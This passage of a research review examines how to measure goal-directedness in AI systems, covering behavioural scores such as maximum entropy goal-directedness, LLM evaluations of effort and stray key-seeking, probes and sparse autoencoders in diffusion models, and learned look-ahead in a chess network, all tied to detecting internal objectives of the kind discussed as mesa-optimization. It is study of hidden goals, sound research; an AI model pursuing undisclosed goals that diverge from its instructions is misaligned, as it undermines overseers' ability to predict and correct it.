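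Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They count AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without looking ahead, as an agent because its goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state, while its rule is a huge list of numerical weights. So a network that does no search can be an agent on this definition, although Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimizer.

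### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we predict a system if we assume it is pursuing a given goal than if we guess at random. Let U(d) be how well option d serves the goal. Their model of an imperfect agent chooses d with probability

π_β(d) = exp(β · U(d)) / (sum of exp(β · U(d′)) over all options d′)

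where β measures how reliably the agent picks good options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best one. Among all ways of choosing that do equally well on U, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. This is where the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, comes from. With n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

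where the average runs over the choices that the system actually makes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up and U takes account of what can happen later.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, about 0.69, which makes the model predict a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that goes there half the time scores 0.

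A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and avoiding the cheese that often is equally unlikely to be one. They mention that such scores could be given a minus sign.

The measure provably has three properties we would want. Doubling U or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The score ranges from zero, for a system that chooses at random, to the logarithm of the number of options (summed over decisions), for a system that always takes the uniquely best one. And a system scores zero for any goal its choices can't affect.

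When the goal is unknown, one can search a family of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues scored both the true goal and the best-fitting goal in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to walk from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they replaced more of the agent's best moves with random ones. They then made the task easier by extending the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if it wanted only those.

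### Why a sampler always has a goal

Suppose an image generator produces each possible picture x with probability p(x). Let its goal be to make log p(x) as high as possible, and set β to 1. The model of an imperfect agent then predicts picture x with probability

exp(log p(x)) / (sum of exp(log p(x′)) over all pictures x′) = p(x)

because exponentiating undoes the logarithm and the probabilities already add up to one. The prediction is perfect. Anything that samples from a distribution p therefore behaves exactly like a noisy maximizer of log p, whatever p is and however the system works inside. A bent coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time gets the same 0.19 nats for "wanting" heads as the mouse gets for wanting cheese.

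The score with this goal is log n minus the entropy of p, so it mostly measures how predictable the outputs are. For 32-by-32-pixel colour images, log n is about 17,000 nats. A generator whose images need 3 bits per value on average, instead of the 8 bits of pure noise, would score about 10,600. A broken generator that returned the same grey square every time would score the full 17,000. The score also grows with the size of the image, so comparing it with the mouse's 0.69 makes little sense.

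In language models, β is the inverse of the temperature, a setting users can change to control how randomly tokens are drawn. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles β and raises the first probability to 0.94. The goal description predicts this correctly, but only because it restates the temperature formula.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough possible goals. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. To avoid this, they measure goals over something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. An image generator's action is the pixels it produces, so we have to measure its goals over something that depends on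 those pixels.

We might test for the goal of making the picture match the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for a cat and half for a dog, and the generator draws the right animal 99 per cent of the time. If we treat the animal as a choice between two options, the generator scores 0.64 nats, almost the maximum. A generator that ignored its prompts would score zero. But a vending machine that offers two snacks and delivers the one the customer chose 99 per cent of the time also scores 0.64.

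Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives a different answer for log p. One of the priors they discuss halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Describing the generator as a device requires specifying p, and describing it as an agent that has log p as its objective also requires specifying the logarithm and the rule for choosing. If this takes 20 more bits, the prior odds are about a million to one against the agent. Both descriptions predict exactly the same pictures, so observing more pictures can't change the odds.

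### Shorter descriptions and changed conditions

According to the philosopher McAllister, Dennett proposed two criteria for telling real patterns from ones that an observer merely reads into the data: economy of description and projectability, which means that the pattern continues to hold in new cases. The log p goal fails the first because it is no shorter than the distribution it is supposed to explain. "It wants to draw what the prompt asks for" does much better, because it lets us predict in nine words what a few billion weights will do with most prompts, though not which cat will appear.

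How economical a goal explanation is depends on the alternative explanations, though. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends explaining an animal's behaviour by its desire for food, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases. A thermostat has a single mechanism that covers everything we might explain by saying it wants the room to be warm. A diffusion model's loop is also a single mechanism, and it covers every picture the model makes. If the goal explanation has an advantage here, it must come from the denoiser, which might use different computations for cats and for bridges, but we can't tell from the pictures whether it does.

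Projectability gives a clearer result. If the sampler were trying to maximize log p but lacked the computation to do it, more steps should bring it closer to the maximum. As we saw in the last section, more steps instead bring the outputs closer to the right distribution. So "noisy maximizer of log p" describes the outputs perfectly under the original conditions but wrongly predicts what happens when we add steps.

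Observing a system under its usual conditions may not be enough to predict what it will do under others, even if we know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. It has correctly learned that treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of patients and treatment B in 60 per cent, and how these results are associated with blood pressure. The hospital then gives it patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value.

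| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models of cause and effect fit everything the AI has seen. They lead to opposite choices for the new patients but the same choices for its usual ones, so an observer can't tell from its past behaviour which model it has.

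Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one option under this kind of change, assuming the system is competent in its old environment and optimizes a known goal. Ruling out an option is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. The result supports testing directly under changed conditions, because for many changes no amount of old data can replace the test.

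### Whether there is anything objective to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases that are difficult for behavioural measures. If the mouse's grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every strategy is again optimal. MEG is zero in the first case, but they reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

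This seems to misread the score. MacDermott and colleagues say it measures the *evidence* that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. A mouse in a grid without cheese gives us no evidence about whether it likes cheese, so its score should be zero.

The objection about granularity is harder to meet. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. We can always add another condition to a goal that the behaviour so far doesn't test, so new tests can separate any two candidate goals but never all of them. The CliffWorld agent that seemed to want only the nearest squares is one example. Another is Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might be seeking doors or red things.

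Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice whose choices depend on each other. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limitation hardly matters for an image generator working alone, but it matters much more for a language model that negotiates with people or other models.

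They are no more hopeful about finding goals by looking inside a system. They criticize *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which defines goal-directedness as a ratio. It is the probability of getting a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) by picking a random reward function and solving for a nearly optimal policy, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. A stricter version compares *sparse* rewards, which only a few states or transitions give, with ordinary ones, because an agent needs more foresight to earn sparse rewards. Xu and Rivera estimate these ratios by training a classifier. In small artificial worlds, the best clue that a policy was optimized was that it seldom had the agent stay where it was.

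In an experiment on language models, researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, grading some on one random token per text and others on every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also rank models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed those graded on ten tokens in between. But the classifier detects how a model was trained, and inferring goals from that requires a further argument. It isn't obvious that a model graded on one random token needs any more foresight than a model graded on all of them.

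Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to such probes is that different networks can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal mechanisms. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than it looks, because their probes used activations, not raw weights, and their models were all copies of one original. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so goals are particularly hard to detect in the weights of separately trained networks.

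Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to the reply that the measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that users state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. They therefore disagree with defenders of the measures less than their title suggests. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it relative to, and we don't conclude that speed is a matter of opinion. But everyone measures cars against the road, and there is no agreement yet on which variables to use for goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run systems in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first assigning goals to the systems.

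### The model and the character it portrays

A behavioural test of a language model may also measure the goals of a person the model is simulating, rather than the model's own. On the "simulators" view, which the LessWrong respondent in the first section relied on, a language model trained to predict text resembles a simulation of the world that the text comes from. The simulated people, or *simulacra*, can have goals that the simulation lacks. For example, a prompt about an earthquake may lead the model to write what reporters who want a story would say about it.

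Suppose a model writes the salesman's lines in a conversation about a used car. The lines steer towards a sale, so they would score highly on a measure whose target is "the customer buys the car". If the same model writes the customer's lines, it haggles, and the measured goal is now a low price. The weights have not changed, so it makes more sense to attribute these goals to the characters than to the model. We would have better reason to attribute a goal to the model if the goal persisted across characters, for example if every character steered the conversation towards the same brand of car.

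Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something that might persist in this way, namely how fully a model uses its abilities for whatever goal the prompt gives it. They define

GD = (R − R_0) / (R_c − R_0)

where R is the model's average result, R_0 the result of acting at random, and R_c the result it would get by fully using its capabilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm, then GD is 2/3. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing as well as it is able to.

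To find R_c for this task, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate one block's height from noisy measurements, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that separating ability from willingness in this way could avoid some of the odd cases they raise.

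None of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The longer text that the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop in measurements.

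The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement did not bring it near its full ability. This is some evidence that effort depends partly on the model and not just on the character in the prompt. However, the tasks all took place in the same world of blocks, and none asked the models to play different people. Everitt and colleagues also tested only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring the blocks because it was pursuing brevity.

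Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found what may be a competing goal of this kind. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a target square. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 trials. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key 67 per cent of the time.

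An observer could say that the model has a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instructions. That fits the simulators view fairly well, because a typical player in a text about a game does pick up keys. One could test between the two explanations by describing the same grid as a warehouse, or giving the key another name, and seeing whether the attraction disappears.

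They cite Rajcic and Søgaard among their reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. A wrong move might be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about where the walls are. So they trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations, to reconstruct the map as the model represents it. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. In the most maze-like grids, the figure fell to 37 per cent. The probe also located the target to within two squares on average. But the prompt had already given the model the target's position, and a model without the goal of reaching the target could represent that position just as well.

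## What has been found inside image diffusion models

Behavioural tests do not settle what the denoiser computes between receiving a noisy image and returning its estimate, or whether any of that computation serves as an objective. To investigate this, some researchers have derived formulas that predict the images a network generates and examined what the formulas must include. Others have measured and altered the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another.

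### Pictures made from patches

A perfect denoiser would only reproduce training images, so a real model can produce new images only because its denoiser is imperfect. Kamb and Ganguli argue that two limits explain most of this novelty in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The first is *locality*, meaning that the estimate for each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The second is *equivariance*, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the same filters apply everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derive the denoiser with the smallest error among those that obey both limits.

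With squared error, the best guess for a pixel is its average value given whatever evidence the guess may use. An unrestricted denoiser can use the whole noisy image, which leads to the weighted average of training images in the first section. A local denoiser can use only the patch P around the pixel, so it averages over the training patches that could have produced P. If it also has to treat all positions alike, P could have come from anywhere in any training image. Let P_1, …, P_M be all the training patches of the right size, and c_1, …, c_M the pixels at their centres. The estimate for the pixel is

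x̂_0 = w_1 · c_1 + … + w_M · c_M

where each weight w_j is proportional to exp(−‖P − √a · P_j‖² / (2(1 − a))) and the weights add up to one. This is the ideal denoiser's formula with patches in place of whole images.

With equivariance alone, the sampler could produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different images, but only in their original positions. With both, it can place a patch anywhere the patch fits its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli prove, under mild conditions, that each pixel of the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings.

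Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. If black is −1, white is +1 and patches are 3 by 3 pixels, the formula becomes

x̂_0 = tanh(√a · S / (1 − a))

where S is the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch. This is the earlier example with two data points, with S in place of x. Suppose a is 0.5, the nine values add up to 0.9, and the centre value is −0.3. The estimate for the centre is then 0.85, because its neighbours outweigh it. An unrestricted denoiser would add up the values in the whole image, so all the pixels would get the same estimate and the picture would end up entirely black or entirely white. With small patches, distant regions can turn out differently. The finished picture only has to obey the rule that each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. For instance, if an image 32 pixels wide consists of 16 vertical bands,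 each two pixels wide and either black or white, it obeys the rule whatever the colours of the bands. There are 65,536 such images, from a training set of two.

Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures they produced. The networks were ResNets, which here are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and U-Nets, which shrink the image and enlarge it again so that some layers cover much more of it. They measured agreement by r², roughly the share of the variation in a network's pixel values that the formula's output accounts for.

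| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Median r² between predicted and actual pictures. The value for the U-Net on faces comes from the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions. The paper's abstract gives slightly different medians, such as 0.95 for CIFAR-10.*

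This is close agreement for a formula with no trained weights, although Kamb and Ganguli did calibrate one part of it, the patch size, to the trained networks before making their predictions. The best patch size shrinks during a run.

The formula also predicts the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. The formula has no mechanism for counting legs, and apparently the networks don't either. Late in a run, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the image further apart than that don't directly affect each other.

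The formula's predictions are less accurate for networks with self-attention, a type of layer that lets every part of the image affect every other part. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median r² over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the formula's, and some were coherent but looked little like the prediction. In the largest group, the network seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic of patches into a recognizable object and smooth the background around it. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

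Predicting a network's pictures doesn't show how the network computes them. As with the two programs for the ideal denoiser in the second section, a network could match the patch formula without storing or comparing patches. But the formula predicts most of what small convolutional networks produce without assuming an objective for the whole picture, so that assumption is unnecessary for these networks.

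### Locality in the network or in the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the training images rather than from limits built into the network. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a pixel's neighbours are much better evidence about it than distant pixels are. A network that could use the whole image would therefore still learn to rely mostly on nearby pixels.

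They support this with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies and adds its inputs. The filter breaks an image down into principal components, the patterns along which the training images vary most. It multiplies each component by

SNR / (SNR + 1)

where SNR is the ratio of the component's variance in the data to the variance of the noise. A component with nine times the variance of the noise keeps 90 per cent of its size, while one with a ninth of the noise's variance keeps 10 per cent. As the noise falls, the filter keeps more of every component, and the estimate for each pixel comes to depend almost entirely on that pixel's own value. This explains why the region of influence shrinks during a run without any reference to convolutional filters.

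Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much each input pixel affected an output pixel in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The regions of influence were similar in the two networks, although the transformer's attention layers can connect any two parts of the image. In a network trained on centred faces, the regions had complicated shapes that depended on the output pixel's position, and some connected the two eyes, for example.

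They also added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. Pixels inside the W were good evidence about each other's colour, however far apart they were. At low noise levels, the network's region of influence took the shape of a W. The architecture hadn't changed, so the data must have caused the difference.

Finally, they replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the training data, so that they no longer had to measure anything in a trained network. The first version of their paper reports these results:

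| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

*Mean r² with the pictures of a trained U-Net, over 128 samples. A negative value is worse than predicting the average pixel value everywhere.*

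Kamb and Ganguli's formula does much worse here than in their own tests. Some of the gap may come from using means instead of medians and from differences between the networks, but these seem unlikely to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, it would be unwise to rely on the exact values in either.

The two explanations of locality are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet can't use pixels outside a 17-by-17 region, whatever the data. Their U-Net can use the whole image, but it seems to have learned to track absolute position only for faces, where eyes and mouths appear in much the same places in every picture. So the data determine which pixels are worth using among those the architecture lets a network use. Lukoianov and colleagues themselves accept, in the abstract of a revised version of their paper,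 that architecture affects picture quality.

The last row of the table matters more for our question than the dispute does. The second network had the same design and training data as the first but different random starting weights, and it predicted the first network's pictures far better than any formula did. So the two networks must share some regularity in how they turn noise into pictures, and the formulas don't capture it. Lukoianov and colleagues assume that the region of influence is the same for every input image and calculate it only from correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas a trained network can use more complicated patterns.

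Later theorists have extended the patch formula more than they have tested it. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) restates it within a unified framework, and *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) derives a description of its long-distance behavior. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a similar idealized model with trained networks but cautions that details such as edge padding prevent even a small U-Net from being exactly local or equivariant.

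### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

The formulas concern small networks, mostly without text prompts. Stable Diffusion also has to place several objects in a scene, and an early study found that its activations contain information about the layout. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) chose a version trained on flat images without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept the 617 suitable ones. One existing vision program marked the main foreground object in each finished picture, and another estimated the relative distance of every pixel. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, to predict these labels from the network's self-attention layers.

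At the last step, the foreground probes achieved an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 on pictures they hadn't been trained on. The Dice coefficient is twice the area where two regions overlap divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best result was 0.30. For depth, the average error was 0.47, while the random network's lowest was 0.95.

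This information appears early. At step 5, the foreground probes already scored 0.84, while a similar probe on the separate network that expands the compressed image into pixels scored only 0.15, because the compressed image was still noisy. For one picture of a hotel room, the depth probe recovered the layout by step 5, but the vision program couldn't estimate depth from the partly denoised picture until step 11. The denoiser therefore extracts layout information that is hard to recover from its input by other means.

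A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used what their probe found, Chen and colleagues moved the foreground region by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the moved region, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 trials, the foreground object in the new picture matched the target region with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar experiment on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. By moving the target region repeatedly, they also made a series of pictures in which a motorbike crosses the scene.

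So the network contains a representation of the scene, and changing it changes the picture. The optimization towards a target took place in the researchers' code, which adjusted the activations to fit the new region. The network then produced a picture consistent with the altered activations, and nothing suggests that it compared possible positions for the motorbike. Training to remove noise is enough to explain the representation, since information about where an object ends helps in estimating the noise near its edge.

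The quality of a network's representations also depends on the noise level. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how well what an image shows can be identified from the network's activations. The best results came at intermediate noise levels, where the denoiser removes irrelevant detail but keeps what distinguishes one class of image from another. As a model begins to memorize its training images, this peak fades and the results get steadily worse with more noise. The peak is a sign that a model can produce new pictures, but it is not evidence about whether the model prefers some pictures to others.

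### When layout and style become fixed

Linear probes can find only the properties that researchers choose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the diffusion model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a recognizable concept.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion v1.4. To label a direction the autoencoders had learned, they checked which objects in the finished pictures filled the regions where it was active. They then used the labels to predict where the objects named in 5,000 new prompts would appear.

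When predictions were made from activations at the first step, before the sampler had changed the image, the predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 26 per cent of the total area they covered. These predictions are rough, but the denoiser's estimate of the clean image shows nothing recognizable at that stage. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off. If the sampler adds no noise during a run, the layout is predictable in principle from the start, and the experiment shows that some of it can be read from the activations after a single pass through the network.

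Tinaz and colleagues also intervened at different points in the run. To move an object, they strengthened its directions in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. Early in the run, this put bees, books and dogs in the chosen quarter, although it took a strong intervention. In the middle, it failed to move objects, but in one picture it turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book. Near the end, it changed only small details.

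Style becomes fixed later than layout. Early in the run, strengthening a direction associated with cartoons throughout the image rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. The same kind of intervention in the middle of the run gave the picture a cartoon style and left the objects in place, while at the end it affected only texture.

This order doesn't require a plan, although it resembles the way a painter plans a composition before adding detail. Noise hides fine detail first, so at the beginning of a run the denoiser can only estimate broad features such as layout. Lukoianov and colleagues' account of the Wiener filter, which has no plan, predicts the same order. The order also fits the earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues, in which the sampler absorbed early disturbances but left late ones visible.

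Where a concept appears in the network also changes during denoising. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for many layers and all the denoising steps, so researchers can follow a concept through a run. Activity related to a concept moves from the early layers, which shrink the image, to the middle and later layers, with different directions becoming active in turn. The method can also erase objects, nudity and styles from pictures, though sometimes traces remain or another concept replaces the erased one. A denoiser would produce such replacements if it only filled the gap with something common in similar training images, so replacements alone don't show that it is trying to complete the picture.

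### Representation, direction and evaluation

A network may contain a *representation* of the scene, such as where the motorbike is. It may contain a *direction*, meaning the next change to make to the image. It may also contain an *evaluation*, which ranks alternatives by some criterion and so determines which one the network produces. Only an evaluation would be an internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and a network could have the other two without it.

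Chen et al. and Tinaz et al. have shown that Stable Diffusion contains representations that affect its pictures. A denoiser works by producing directions, so no special experiment is needed to show that it has them, and the patch formulas predict many of them for small networks. Having a direction doesn't imply having an evaluation, because Horvat and Pfister showed that a denoiser can sample perfectly without following the slope of any single quantity. None of the studies in this section demonstrates an evaluation.

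The patch formula scores every training patch, but only by how well the patch explains the noisy input, which is also the criterion in the ideal denoiser's formula. A doctor who asks which disease best explains a patient's symptoms also compares alternatives without preferring that the patient have one disease over another.

An experiment to find an evaluation could start from a noisy image that might become either of two pictures. With the prompt "an animal in a basket", for example, slightly different runs from the same noisy image might produce a cat about half the time and a dog otherwise. Probes might show that the activations represent both animals at this point, but a denoiser that averages over the possible pictures would also represent both. The researchers would therefore need to find a value attached to each animal that predicts which one appears. They would then swap the two values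 while leaving the noisy image and the representations of the animals unchanged. If runs that would have produced a cat now produced a dog, and vice versa, the values would be affecting the choice.

Researchers would still have to rule out having found only a direction for "more dog", like those in Tinaz and colleagues' dictionary. Such a direction favours dogs wherever it is added, whereas a score favours whichever candidate it is attached to. Raising the cat's score should therefore produce a cat, and the same mechanism should settle a choice between a church and a barn. If the scores depended only on how well each candidate explained the noisy image, the network would be comparing explanations, as the doctor does. If they also depended on a feature of the predicted result, such as whether the animal had the right number of legs, and changing that feature changed the choice, we would have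 much better evidence of an objective for pictures.

The lack of evidence for an evaluation partly reflects how few people have looked. *SAeUron* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to remove unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion, notes that only a few earlier studies had applied such tools to text-to-image models. More have followed, such as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), but a method that finds objects and styles well could easily miss an evaluation. Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders process each position in the image separately, and their automatic labels come from objects that fill the same region as an active direction. A signal about how well the whole picture fits together would have no such region, so it would probably go unlabelled. Researchers have found planning in some other kinds of network by using experiments designed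 to detect it. Tinaz and colleagues expect newer transformer-based image models to contain concepts similar to those in Stable Diffusion v1.4, but they did not test any.

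## Finding search and planning inside trained networks

The last section described an experiment that would swap the values attached to a cat and a dog inside an image model. Researchers have run similar experiments on networks that play chess, continue number sequences or write verse, where it is clearer what a plan would look like.

The internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe has several parts, and a network can have some without the others, so it helps to look for each one separately. A *plan* is a representation of a later step or result that affects what the network does now. An *evaluation* is a score for how good an option is. A *comparison* uses the scores of several options to determine which one the network produces. A *stable goal* is a criterion that stays the same across situations.

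### From reading a plan to altering it

Researchers usually start by using a probe to read a future step from the network's activations, as Chen and colleagues did to read the layout of a picture. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. For example, a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no plan.

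The next step is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes as it should if the representation encodes a plan. Researchers can set an activation to zero, strengthen it, or replace it with its value from a run on a different input (activation patching). As a control, they also need to alter other activations by a similar amount, because if that had the same effect, the result would not be evidence of a plan.

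For language models, Hanna and Ameisen also require that the representation cause the model to write the planned word later (*forward planning*) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). Suppose a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If deleting that representation stopped the model from writing "Austin" after "is", the representation would meet the requirement for forward planning. It would probably not meet the one for backward planning, because the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was called.

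A plan that passes both tests may still be the only option the network represents. To show that the network compares options, researchers have to find two of them and change the prospects of one without altering the other.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a program that explores possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network takes in a board and gives a probability to every legal move in one pass, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

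Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

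They tested this by patching. For each puzzle they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra piece, chosen to alter the network's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original. At layer 10, patching the square of White's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of the 61 squares not directly involved in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

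They also traced how information travels between squares. Attention heads, the components that pass it along, each have a table of 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, a single weight often carries information from the square of White's second move to the square of White's first. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, blocking the information that rook heads pass on from h4 should hide what a rook there could do. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue beyond White's second move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could also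 read White's second move from the network with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent from a copy with random weights.

This is strong evidence of a plan, but the positions were chosen because they seemed to require one, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such comparison in 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where the network gave each first move a probability of about a half. Patching the square of the player's second move in line B often made the first move of line A more likely, and the same held with the lines swapped.

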